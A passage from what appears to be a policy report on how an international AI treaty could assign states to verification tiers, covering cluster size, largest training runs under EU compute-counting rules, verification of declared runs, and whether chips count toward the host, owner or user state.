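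Malaysia's high rank would depend on a foreign company, since DayOne is based in Singapore. A campus like this shows that its host has land, electricity and permission to import chips, but not that it has researchers who could train a frontier model or that its government controls what the chips are used for. The treaty's attribution rule would determine whether the campus counts toward Malaysia.

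Like China, and for a similar reason, the invented state with a hundred sites of 2,000 H100e each would rank too low. If every eightfold increase in the number of sites divides effective compute by 1.5, its 200,000 H100e could train about as well as 80,000 in one place, which is forty times its official cluster size. Its government would first have to take the chips away from their commercial users, which would be difficult to do quietly, so 80,000 is closer to what the state could do in an emergency than to what it does in an ordinary year.

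### Usefulness for placing states

Outsiders can find a very large campus and estimate its power, but they can't see how its chips are connected. Links to other sites are even harder to observe. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that large cloud companies could use the large amount of unused fiber in the ground across the United States, so a new connection may not require visible construction. Much of what the public knows about Microsoft's linked campuses comes from the company's announcements.

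A government could also understate this metric without reporting a false figure, by using a distance rule to declare two connected campuses as separate clusters. Operators can use software to change which sites work together, so a correct declaration could become wrong within a day. A treaty would do better to count the chips that could work together over existing links, rather than those that currently do, but inspectors would need network plans and access to the equipment to check this.

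*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes physically limiting the data entering and leaving small groups of chips, for instance 128 at a time, so that the chips could still serve text to users but could not efficiently join a larger training run. This would let inspectors control cluster size. The limits would have to be much stricter than older training methods suggest, given Google DeepMind's results at less than 1 Gbps. Baker and colleagues likewise say verifiers must rule out large, decentralized collections of chips, as well as hidden data centers.

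Among the largest clusters, size is still strongly linked to frontier capability. The five sites with the most computing speed in Epoch AI's November ranking were Colossus 2, Stargate Abilene, New Carlisle, Fairwater Atlanta and a Google campus in Pryor, Oklahoma. All of them belong to or serve companies that develop leading models. But the small size of a state's largest cluster is weak evidence that the state cannot train such a model, and this evidence will weaken as training across sites improves.

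A treaty could therefore use a very large cluster as a reason to examine a state more closely, after checking who controls the site. It should not put a state in a lighter tier just because its biggest cluster is small.

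## The largest training run

The largest training run, the last of the five candidate metrics, measures what a developer did with the chips. A large cluster may be training one enormous model, training many small ones or answering customers' questions, and its size doesn't show which. The European Union already has official rules for counting the compute used in a training run.

### Two ways to calculate the size of a run

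A study for the European Commission's science service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, explains both standard methods. One starts from the model and its data:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter. Making a prediction takes about two (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to change the parameters takes about four. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations (FLOP). A more detailed calculation, which accounts for the length of the texts, gives 4.06 × 10^25, about 7% more. The six-operation formula is for "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. For a mixture of experts, analysts count only the parameters that are active for each token.

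The other method is the hardware calculation already used for H100s: chips × peak speed × utilization × time in seconds. Utilization, the achieved share of peak speed, is typically 20 to 60% when training language models. At 40% utilization, the 16,384 H100s that Meta used would need about 68 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is within the usual two to four months for leading runs.

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They suggest that developers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean. This is reasonable if developers are honest, but under a treaty, a developer could halve its official total by understating one of two equal estimates by a factor of four. Using the higher estimate would be safer.

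The methods also differ in what a developer has to reveal. The first requires the model's design and dataset size, which companies guard closely. The second requires hardware records, which are usually less sensitive. This is one reason Erben and colleagues prefer the second method.

### The largest run a site could carry out

Outsiders can estimate the number of chips at a site and their speed, but they have to assume the utilization and the running time. Cottier and Bye's central estimate for Huawei's Horinger campus is 81,000 H100e. If all of that hardware worked on one job for 90 days at 40% utilization, using 16-bit numbers, the run would come to:

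81,000 × 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP

The next table shows how long training runs of different sizes would take on Colossus 2, again at 40% utilization. It uses Epoch AI's latest figure for the cluster, 1,475,000 H100e.

| Size of run (FLOP) | 16 H100s | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 18 days | 5 minutes | 17 seconds |
| 10^24 | 5 years | 9 hours | 29 minutes |
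| 10^25 | 50 years | 3.6 days | 5 hours |
| 10^26 | 500 years | 36 days | 2 days |

The table gives five years for a run of 10^24 FLOP on sixteen H100s, while the assumptions of Scher and colleagues imply two. Either would be extremely long for a run of that size, which Horinger could finish within a working day.

A training run at Horinger could exceed the figure of 2.5 × 10^26. With 141,000 H100e (the top of Cottier and Bye's 90% interval), 60% utilization and a 180-day run, the total would be 1.3 × 10^27, about five times as much. Training on 8-bit numbers could double that if the chips support it. A treaty body that wanted a dependable ceiling would have to use these generous assumptions, which would overstate what most sites could do in practice.

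Such ceilings help check high limits but not low ones. A run of 10^27 FLOP in 90 days requires about 325,000 H100e at 40% utilization, and a single site of that size would be hard to hide. A run of 10^24 FLOP requires only about 325 H100e, which use about a third of a megawatt. A site of 10,000 H100e, near the limit of what satellites reliably detect, could complete 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. Outsiders therefore cannot rule out a run of 10^25 FLOP in any state that might have obtained that many chips.

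A treaty also could not use the ceiling as a substitute for the run. If the treaty body assumed the same utilization and running time for every state, it would multiply each state's computing speed by the same constant, and states would rank exactly as they do by speed.

Inspectors cannot infer the size of the actual run from the hardware alone, because the same hardware can do very different work. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated how many runs of that size the largest site could complete in a month. That site could instead spend the month on part of one much larger run, or on serving customers. To tell these uses apart, inspectors would need evidence from inside the site, such as job records or the traffic between chips.

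### What developers disclose

Developers rarely publish how much compute they used, and those that do often don't explain how they calculated it, according to Erben and colleagues. Most public figures are therefore outside estimates. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models*, which uses Epoch AI's data, marks whether each figure came from the developer or from Epoch AI. Some estimates are based on the hardware and training time, others on the budget or the model's benchmark scores.

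The last method, estimating compute from a model's scores, is the weakest. Epoch AI looked for models that might have used more than 10^25 FLOP by finding any that scored at least as well as the lowest-scoring models known to have passed that level. The developers of several of these models had published too little for a direct estimate. Developers need less compute each year to reach a given score, so an estimate based on scores can be too high for a newer model.

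In mid-2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The record may well be higher now. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval from fourfold to sixfold. At that rate, 17 months of growth after Grok 4's release would bring the largest run to about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026. Colossus 2 could complete such a run in about 100 days, but this doesn't show that anyone has done it.

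The public record for late 2026 is thus uncertain by about a factor of ten. If a treaty put a tier boundary at 10^27 FLOP, these figures would not be enough to tell whether even the United States had crossed it.

Regulators can learn more about training runs than the public does. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the compute, training time and energy they used, and to give this information to the EU's AI Office on request. A treaty could impose a similar duty, but it would have to cover models that companies and governments never release.

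### The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer then has to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, according to the European Parliament's overview, *AI Act* (2025). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million.

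The threshold is already dated, since Grok 4 exceeded it about fiftyfold. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed it within months. The Commission had not committed to an update, he wrote, although experts and EU governments had asked for one. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 so that regulators can focus on the most advanced models.

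The law places duties on companies rather than states. A treaty that assigned states to tiers by their largest training run would still need the same kind of rules about what to count, and the EU has the most experience in writing them.

### What belongs to a run

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) start from the principle that developers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. Erben and colleagues, whose study does not represent the Commission's position, propose a narrower test. They would count a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training material that depends on the model's current state.

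The table applies both approaches to an invented model.

| Work | FLOP | Commission's guidelines | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on general data | 7 × 10^24 | counted | counted |
| Reinforcement learning | 2 × 10^24 | counted | counted |
| Generating reusable private training data | 2 × 10^24 | counted | left out |
| An abandoned training run | 3 × 10^24 | left out | left out |
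| Total | 14 × 10^24 | 11 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 |

The developer used 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP in total. The model is above the 10^25 threshold under the Commission's guidelines but below it under the narrower test.

Compute is easy to count for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. It is harder to count for reinforcement learning because the simple formula with the factor of 6 leaves out the compute used to generate the model's attempts at a task. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and only 10^11 to learn from it, so counting only the learning step would have missed more than 99% of the compute. The guidelines have no separate rule for such attempts, but their rule for private synthetic data would cover them.

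Synthetic data is training data that a model has generated. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the European Commission wants it to count the compute for all 100. Developers need not count publicly available synthetic data, because they often cannot distinguish it from other public data. Erben and colleagues would exclude all reusable synthetic data, arguing that its value does not depend on one model and that auditors would struggle to trace its origin. They acknowledge that the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count.

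The guidelines exclude exploratory work and failed experiments if they helped only by teaching the researchers something. This makes sense for a law about products, since a failed run contributes no parameters to the model on sale. A treaty that sorts states should count this work, because a developer that abandoned a run after 10^26 FLOP had the hardware to attempt it, even if the run produced no model.

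Compute counts can differ more for combined models. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 10^25 FLOP each and merges them into a mixture of experts. Under the guidelines, the total would be 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component, at 10^25 FLOP, although they concede that developers could exploit this rule to hide compute.

Fine-tuning another party's model is the most awkward case for a treaty. When a developer continues to train its own model, the EU adds the new compute to the model's earlier total. When another company modifies the model, that company takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If it cannot know or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other models. The European Commission's *General FAQ*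 says that most fine-tuning will stay below the threshold.

Suppose a company downloads a foreign model that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train and trains it further with 9 × 10^24 FLOP. That is 30% of the original compute, so the company does not become a provider under the EU's rule. The draft by Scher and colleagues would forbid the same modification, because it is 90 times the draft's limit for further training. A treaty would also have to specify whether the state's largest run was the 9 × 10^24 FLOP its own developer used, which better measures the state's own work, or the 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the model in total, which is more informative about the model.

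Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one, raises the same problem. The EU does not count the compute used to train the larger model, so a state could acquire a strong model through a small training run by distilling a larger model from abroad.

The EU counts every operation equally toward the total, whatever its numerical precision, so the same chips can perform twice as many countable FLOP per day in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. It also accepts estimates that are, in the developer's best judgment, within 30% of the true figure. A run reported at 8 × 10^24 FLOP might therefore have used just over 10^25.

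### Checking the runs that states declare

A treaty body could begin by comparing the two standard estimates with each other and with a third based on energy use. Even when a developer reports honestly, the estimates can differ by a factor of two, and Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence that the developer had broken the rules. A tenfold threshold is too loose to enforce tier boundaries less than a factor of ten apart. The comparison also fails if a developer invents numbers that are consistent with each other.

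Cloud companies could provide more independent evidence. They already record which customer used which chips and for how long, and they can see some of the traffic between machines. These records give an upper limit on the size of a customer's run without revealing the model. They are less useful when the cloud company and the developer belong to the same firm, as at Google. Regulators might lack the legal power to demand records held abroad.

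Stronger checks would compare the declared job with what the machines did. Baker and colleagues describe one option in which inspectors rerun part of the declared training on trusted hardware and see whether it gives the same result. Inspectors also use sensors in the data center, such as power meters, to estimate all the work its chips did, then compare that total with the sum of the declared jobs. If a site had the capacity for 10^26 FLOP over a quarter and its declared jobs added up to only 4 × 10^25, the operator would have to explain the rest, for instance by showing that the chips had been idle.

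### Looking for undeclared runs

Comparing totals accounts for the use of known data centers, but not for hidden sites or scattered chips. The study by Baker and colleagues covers the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months at 40% utilization would complete about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so a limit of 10^24 FLOP would require checks on a smaller scale than the study considers.

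Erben and colleagues list several ways to find undeclared runs:

- Cloud companies identify customers who rent very large amounts of compute, much as banks identify their clients.
- Regulators keep a map of large clusters and their owners, using public reports, chip sales and satellite images.
- Analysts test released models and look for ones that perform too well for the compute declared.
- Employees report violations through protected channels.

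The first two methods identify only who could have carried out a large run. A 2023 US order, since revoked, required companies to report clusters above 10^20 FLOP/s, or about 100,000 H100e. A cluster just below that limit could complete 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

Performance tests work only on models that outsiders can use, so they would miss a secret government model. They can also cast suspicion on a developer that has only found a more efficient method. Whistleblowers avoid both problems because they can report a run directly, but Baker and colleagues note that how well this works depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A nine-hour run on an existing cluster may involve very few people, whereas a run that occupies a site for months involves many.

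### When the treaty body would find out

The size of a training run is certain only when it ends, and by then the model exists. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit behind the draft by Scher and colleagues, argues for limits on compute because developers learn what a model can do only after training it, which may be too late to contain a dangerous one. If states were assigned to tiers based on completed runs, inspectors would arrive after the run they were meant to monitor.

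The EU tries to get the information earlier. Developers must estimate the total before the main pre-training run begins. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning that they will meet it. Erben and colleagues set out how a developer's knowledge grows:

| Stage | Time before training | What the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Planning infrastructure | 3–12 months | the most compute that will be available |
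| Designing the model | 1–3 months | rough size of the model and dataset |
| Small-scale experiments | 2–6 weeks | a tested design and a better estimate |
| Committing the hardware | up to 2 weeks | the final configuration, with high confidence |

They consider the last stage the best time to notify, since earlier estimates are uncertain and later ones arrive after the spending has begun. But modern hardware can finish a large run in less than two weeks. Horinger could complete 10^25 FLOP in 3.6 days, so a developer that decided late could finish training before its notice was due. A treaty would need to require notice before the run starts, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does, not just within a fixed period of the decision.

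Some training also has no clear beginning or end. A developer may keep updating a model for years, so that the total compute gradually rises past a threshold. The treaty would then have to require regular reports of the running total, and an update whenever the developer changed its plans.

A state's largest past run can understate or overstate what it is able to train now. A state that has just installed a million accelerators but never trained a large model would have a largest run of zero, and would stay in the lightest tier until its first big run was under way. A state that trained one large model and then dismantled its cluster would keep its high figure forever. Counting only runs from the last few years would solve the second problem but not the first.

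### Training runs as evidence for placement

Of the five candidate metrics, the largest training run tracks frontier capability most closely, because it measures computation that goes directly into a model. It is still an imperfect measure, because the compute needed for a given level of ability keeps falling and developers can build on models trained elsewhere.

The largest training run is the hardest of the five metrics to measure from outside. A treaty body could verify a run only with access to job records, machines or staff, and it would normally have that access only in states already in a closely inspected tier. For a lightly inspected state, it would have to rely mostly on the state's declared figure, which the state could easily understate.

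A treaty should therefore assign states to tiers by their hardware first, then use training runs only to move them to stricter tiers. The treaty body could move a state up if it declared a run above the boundary, or if other evidence revealed one, even if its known hardware seemed too small. A state with a large stock of accelerators should not move to a lighter tier because it has declared no run, since it could begin a frontier run within days.

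## Deciding which state a chip belongs to

The choice of attribution rule matters when a chip stands in one country, belongs to a company from a second and runs jobs for a company from a third. The options are:

- Territory: the chip counts toward the state where it stands.
- Ownership: the chip counts toward the home state of the company that owns it.
- Use: the chip counts toward the home state of the company that decides what it computes, such as a customer who rents it through the cloud.

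The territory and ownership rules have counterparts in international law. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes the territorial principle, under which a state may regulate what happens within its borders, and the nationality principle, under which it may regulate its own citizens and companies even abroad. Several governments can therefore have a legal claim to the same data center. Whether a claim gives a government any control depends on the government's power to enforce it and on the company's cooperation.

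### Three data centers under three rules

In May 2025 the presidents of the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) attended the unveiling of a planned 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 would build and American companies would help operate. One part, Stargate UAE, would have 1 GW and serve OpenAI. In its 2025 data on GPU clusters, Epoch AI guessed that this part would provide about 2.5 million H100e when finished, perhaps in 2029. That is more than China's official total for June 2026. The territory rule would make the UAE one of the world's largest AI powers, while the use rule would assign all of Stargate UAE to the United States. Ownership is less clear, because the land, the building and the chips can have different owners. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's Stargate venture as the owner, but a treaty should specify that "owner" means the owner of the chips.

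Reuters' *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, was working with the Southeast Asian firm Aolani Cloud to install about 36,000 B200 chips in Malaysia. At about 2.5 H100e each, the chips would provide about 90,000 H100e, slightly more than Epoch AI's central estimate for Huawei's Horinger campus. They would count toward Malaysia by territory, toward Aolani's home state by ownership and, because ByteDance would rent them, toward China by use.

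This arrangement was possible because American export rules depended on where the chips were. TechSpot, a technology news site, explained in late 2025 that the rules barred companies from shipping the most advanced Nvidia chips to China but allowed a non-Chinese operator in a permitted country to buy them and rent them to Chinese customers.

A cluster can have a chain of tenants. Under the plans that Epoch AI recorded in 2025 for Stargate Abilene in Texas, Oracle would lease the cluster and sublease it to Microsoft, which would rent it to OpenAI. All three companies are American, so the site's roughly one million H100e count toward the United States under every rule.

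| Data center | Territory | Ownership | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE (planned) | UAE | US, if Stargate owns the chips | US |
| Aolani Cloud's B200s (planned) | Malaysia | Aolani's home state | China |
| Stargate Abilene | US | US | US |

If the companies in such a chain came from different countries, a use rule would have to specify which tenant is the user. The most sensible choice is the last one, which chooses the jobs. This definition also works when the model is foreign. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that American infrastructure is helping Chinese models to spread. If an American company runs a Chinese model on its own chips, the user is still American, so the chips should not count toward China.

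### How much the national totals change

Counting chips by who uses them rather than where they are located would raise China's total by 56%, and its share of the world's 20 million H100e from about 9% to about 14%. ChinaTalk estimates that China can rent 1.03 million H100e abroad, with a range of 0.6 to 1.8 million, on top of the 1.82 million in ChinaTalk's ledger of chips inside the country.

The rental figure is the least certain number in ChinaTalk's analysis. It comes from a simulation that starts with a range of possible sizes for each known project, the most important being a cluster that ByteDance and Oracle have in Johor, Malaysia. ChinaTalk added ranges for data centers in the United States, Europe and the rest of Asia, based on tender documents and press reports, then multiplied the result to allow for undiscovered rentals. It also asked the four major American cloud providers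 what share of their compute serves Chinese companies, but none would say.

Inspectors probably can't count on the delay between China and the data centers to stop Chinese developers from using this compute for large training runs. ChinaTalk doubts that developers can do so because of this delay, but a developer that rents one large cluster has all its chips in one place, so the delay between them is short, and its engineers can send instructions from another country. A reader of the ChinaTalk article suggested that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle, and TechSpot reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were already moving AI training offshore.

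Ownership is more concentrated than location. Five American cloud companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* uses Epoch AI's data to estimate that the share rises to about 80% when other American cloud companies are included.

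Richardson and colleagues estimated how much compute the United States could reach by combining territory with the nationality of the operator, the company that runs a data center or sells cloud services from it. They collected 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries outside the United States, worth $360 billion. American companies operated only 18% of the projects but 48% of the investment, which the researchers used as a stand-in for computing capacity. The market-research firm Synergy had put 54% of world capacity inside the United States, so the total came to:

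54% + (46% × 48%) ≈ 76%

For projects with reported AI uses, American companies operated projects accounting for 56% of the investment, which raises the total to 80%. Missing data could change these results substantially. The researchers found no operator for 36% of the investment, and among projects with a known operator the American share was about 75%. If that share held for all foreign projects, the United States could reach nearly 90% of world capacity. But the dataset has little on China, where projects are less likely to have American operators, and this omission biases the estimate upward.

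| Rule | What the figure covers | US share |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | Data-center capacity (Synergy) | 54% |
| Territory | GPU clusters, May 2025 (Epoch AI) | about 75% |
| Ownership | AI chips of US-based cloud companies | about 80% |
| Territory or operator | Data-center capacity (Richardson and colleagues) | 76% |

The two territorial figures differ by more than 20 percentage points, so for the United States the choice of data matters at least as much as the choice of rule. The United States would be in the top tier in any case. The rule matters far more to host states such as the UAE and Malaysia, which could be in the top or bottom tier depending on how the drafters word a single article.

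### Surveys of national compute

Few governments know how much AI compute they have. In 2023 the OECD reported in *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* that no country had data on its national capacity. The Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access 2024* found that few leaders had the right information about what they already owned.

Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins tried to fill the gap from public websites in *Compute North vs. Compute South*. In October 2023, they examined six large American and Chinese cloud providers. They listed every "cloud region", a group of linked data centers that a provider offers under one place name, and recorded which Nvidia chips customers could rent there. They found 187 regions in 39 countries, and 101 of those regions, in 30 countries, had GPUs. The United States, China and 15 other countries had chips suited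 to training. Another 13 had only older chips, better suited to inference. The researchers called the remaining countries the "Compute Desert".

The census recorded types of chip but not quantities, which providers treat as highly confidential. It therefore compared countries by region, and China had more regions with GPUs than the United States (27 to 22), although eight American regions offered the H100 and no Chinese region did. The census also left out Google's TPUs and private clusters like Meta's.

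*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025), a follow-up covering nine providers, separated three levels: where the data centers are, which country's companies own them and which country's companies supply the chips. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that the study found 132 regions with AI accelerators in 33 countries, and that 26 of those regions were in the United States. American companies ran 87 of the regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*. At least 61 of the American-run regions were therefore outside the United States.

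Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had AI data centers on their own soil run by their own companies. Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs* shows that the list shrinks to the United States and China when the chips must also come from a domestic supplier. A treaty could use the origin of chips to decide whose factories inspectors should visit, but not to assign states to tiers, because that would attribute more than 95% of the world's accelerators to the United States.

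The OECD has since automated the method. Its *AI compute* project queries cloud companies' public interfaces and sorts locations into four tiers by the best chip each one offers. A location with a few H100s therefore gets the same rating as one with 100,000. The ratings help a researcher find where to rent an H100, but a metric for placing states in verification tiers needs chip quantities, which the OECD acknowledges its data don't provide.

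Surveys like these also go out of date quickly. In the 2023 census, the UAE's three cloud regions had no GPUs, and Malaysia's only region offered nothing better than the V100, a chip from 2017. Three years later, Malaysia had DayOne's giant campus in Johor. A tier list based on the census would have put both countries near the bottom just before construction increased sharply.

More than 150 countries have almost no AI compute of their own, and their developers rent what they can. The Decoder describes Kenyan startups that work at night, when foreign capacity is cheaper. The territory rule would give these countries a total close to zero, and a light tier would suit nearly all of them. But a government with no data centers could still break the treaty's limits by renting the few hundred H100e needed for a run of 10^24 FLOP.

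### Who can observe each attribution

Location is the easiest attribution to check. Satellites can find large sites, and a chip registry could cover smaller ones. The host government can also ask operators for details. Lehdonvirta and colleagues note that Norway requires data-center operators to register and give basic information about their capabilities and workloads.

Ownership is visible mainly in company filings and contracts. Listed companies have to disclose a good deal, but private firms and joint ventures can be opaque, as the operators missing from Richardson and colleagues' data suggest. Owners know where their chips are. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) describes a US rule that would have required data-center companies to track and regularly report where they had deployed advanced chips worldwide. The US government rescinded the rule in 2025, before its full restrictions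 took effect.

Only the cloud provider's records show who is using a chip. Even the provider may know only the name on the account, which could belong to a subsidiary or a reseller. ChinaTalk argues for a "know your customer" rule, like the one the Biden administration proposed in January 2024, that would require cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. A treaty body would need at least this information from providers in every member state before it could apply a use rule.

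Sales figures by country can misstate where chips are, because companies often sort their sales by the customer's billing address. In its annual report for the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia attributed about 18% of its revenue to Singapore on this basis, yet shipments to Singapore made up less than 2%. Customers had their invoices sent there for hardware that went elsewhere. Using the revenue figures to locate chips would have overstated Singapore's share about ninefold.

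Resellers make billing data even less reliable. Aolani buys its servers from Aivres, which builds them around Nvidia's chips, so Malaysia, Aolani and ByteDance need not appear in Nvidia's record of the sale to Aivres. Assigning chips by billing address can therefore credit a chip to a state that neither hosts, owns nor uses it. The treaty body should ask for delivery addresses and treat billing data only as a lead.

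### The argument for inspecting the host state

Inspectors have to enter a building, and they need the consent of the state where it stands. That state can also cut off the electricity or send in the police. Lehdonvirta and colleagues call territorial jurisdiction the most enforceable kind and point out that small states have it too. The state could also seize the chips in a crisis, though it would need engineers who could run them.

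Host states will object to taking on duties for compute that other countries control. Malaysia, for example, would have to accept the duties of a top-tier state because a Chinese company was training models there, and it might prefer to stay out of the treaty. Drafters could soften this objection by limiting inspection rights to the site, so that Malaysia would admit inspectors to the foreign-run campus but not to its universities and government laboratories.

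A more serious weakness is that a developer can spread its rentals across countries. Suppose the boundary of the top tier is 100,000 H100e on a state's territory, and a company rents 90,000 in each of five countries. The company has 450,000 H100e, but no host crosses the boundary, and the company's home state may not either. Ordinary differences in price, power and permits could lead a company to do this without any intent to evade the tiers. According to The Decoder, ByteDance was also discussing capacity in Indonesia while it planned its Malaysian cluster.

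### The argument for placing the user's state higher

When a rental ends, the host still has its chips, but frontier capability stays mostly with the developer, who keeps the model, the code and the experience. If the treaty is meant to monitor states that can develop leading models, a million H100e that Chinese developers rent in Malaysia should affect China's placement more than Malaysia's.

However, rented compute is less secure than compute at home because the host or the owner's government can end the rental. Counting a rented chip in full therefore overstates what the user could rely on in a conflict. But a short run doesn't need access for long. At 40% utilization, Aolani's 90,000 H100e could complete 10^25 FLOP in a little over three days, probably before any government had decided to intervene.

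Use also changes faster than a treaty body can reclassify states. A customer can double its rental this week and cancel it next month. The treaty would therefore have to count either the largest amount a customer rented over a period such as the past year, or the amount it has a contractual right to use. Counting contracted amounts is better because contracts indicate future as well as past use.

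American companies own most of the chips that foreigners could rent, so much of the evidence of China's use of rented chips would come from companies under American law. Chatham House, a London think tank, describes growing concern even among US allies about the CLOUD Act of 2018, which allows American authorities to demand data that US companies store abroad. Beijing would be very unlikely to accept a tier based on American companies' customer records. Auditors who answer to the treaty body would have to check those records, and Chinese cloud companies would have to open theirs on the same terms.

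### Counting a chip toward more than one state

A treaty can count the same chip toward more than one state. If the tier boundary is a fixed number of H100e, it doesn't matter that the national totals then add up to more than the world's stock. The treaty body could start with the chips on a state's territory, which it can check best, and add the chips that the state's companies rent abroad. It should not subtract domestic chips that foreigners are said to be using, since a government could invent foreign tenants to lower its total.

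Under this rule, Aolani's 90,000 H100e would count toward both Malaysia and China. Malaysia would admit inspectors to the site, and Aolani, as the owner, would report the chips' location and its tenants' names. By ChinaTalk's estimates, China's total would be 2.85 million H100e instead of 1.82 million. Stargate UAE would count toward both the UAE and the United States, while Abilene would count once, because its host and user are the same state.

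The rule would still work before cloud companies disclosed their customers, but less well. China's total would leave out any rentals that China didn't declare and outsiders didn't discover, so it could be too low by as much as 1.8 million H100e, the top of ChinaTalk's range. For a smaller state with few chips at home and a large cloud budget, the total could miss nearly all of the state's compute.

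## Which measures follow frontier capability and which follow commercial use

An attribution rule determines which state a chip counts toward, but not what the chip is used for. A million H100e can be used to train leading language models, answer customers' questions or recommend videos on social media. All three uses add the same amount to a state's total, but only training directly shows that someone in that state can develop a frontier model.

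### Where the compute goes

About 16 million H100e were in operation worldwide at the end of 2025. OpenAI used 10 to 15% of this computing power, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, and the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has since estimated each developer's compute separately:

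| Developer | H100e, December 2025 | 90% range | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

The central estimates add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the total. If new chips take two quarters to go into service instead of one, only about 12 million H100e were operating, and the share was about half. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how Google and Meta divide their chips. Google has said that about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business. Outside estimates from mid-2025 assigned about half of Meta's to recommender systems, which choose posts and advertisements.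 Smaller language-model developers, image generators, biology and robotics probably use much of the remaining compute in the total.

The leading developers also use much of their own compute to serve customers. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about equally between inference and research and development (R&D), which includes training. Epoch AI compiled spending figures for three other developers, using press reports for Anthropic and stock-market filings for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. The next table combines these figures with Epoch AI's 2024 figures for OpenAI.

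| Company | Period | R&D compute | Inference compute | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax | January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai | January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

R&D takes up between half and nearly all of a company's compute, and OpenAI's R&D share changed substantially in one year. A treaty body therefore couldn't reliably estimate each state's research compute by applying one standard discount to its total compute.

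Even within R&D, most compute goes to work other than the final training runs of released models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts those runs at 9.6% of R&D compute spending for OpenAI, 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. The final runs' share of operations performed is probably higher than their share of spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

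By a rough calculation, OpenAI's final training runs used about 0.5% of the world's operating compute. OpenAI had 11% of that compute, used half of its share for R&D, and used about a tenth of its R&D compute for final runs. The calculation combines figures from 2024 and 2025. If the other four leading developers divided their compute as OpenAI did, frontier R&D as a whole used about 19% of the world's operating compute.

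China's total is similarly uninformative. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies need a dedicated training cluster of about 128,000 H100e, and at least 558,000 H100e once inference is included. It reaches its total of 2.8 million by assuming that the fleet is only 20% utilized, because many chips are in reserve, in transit or waiting between jobs. The training cluster is less than 5% of that total, and an error in the assumed utilization would change the total but not the size of the cluster.

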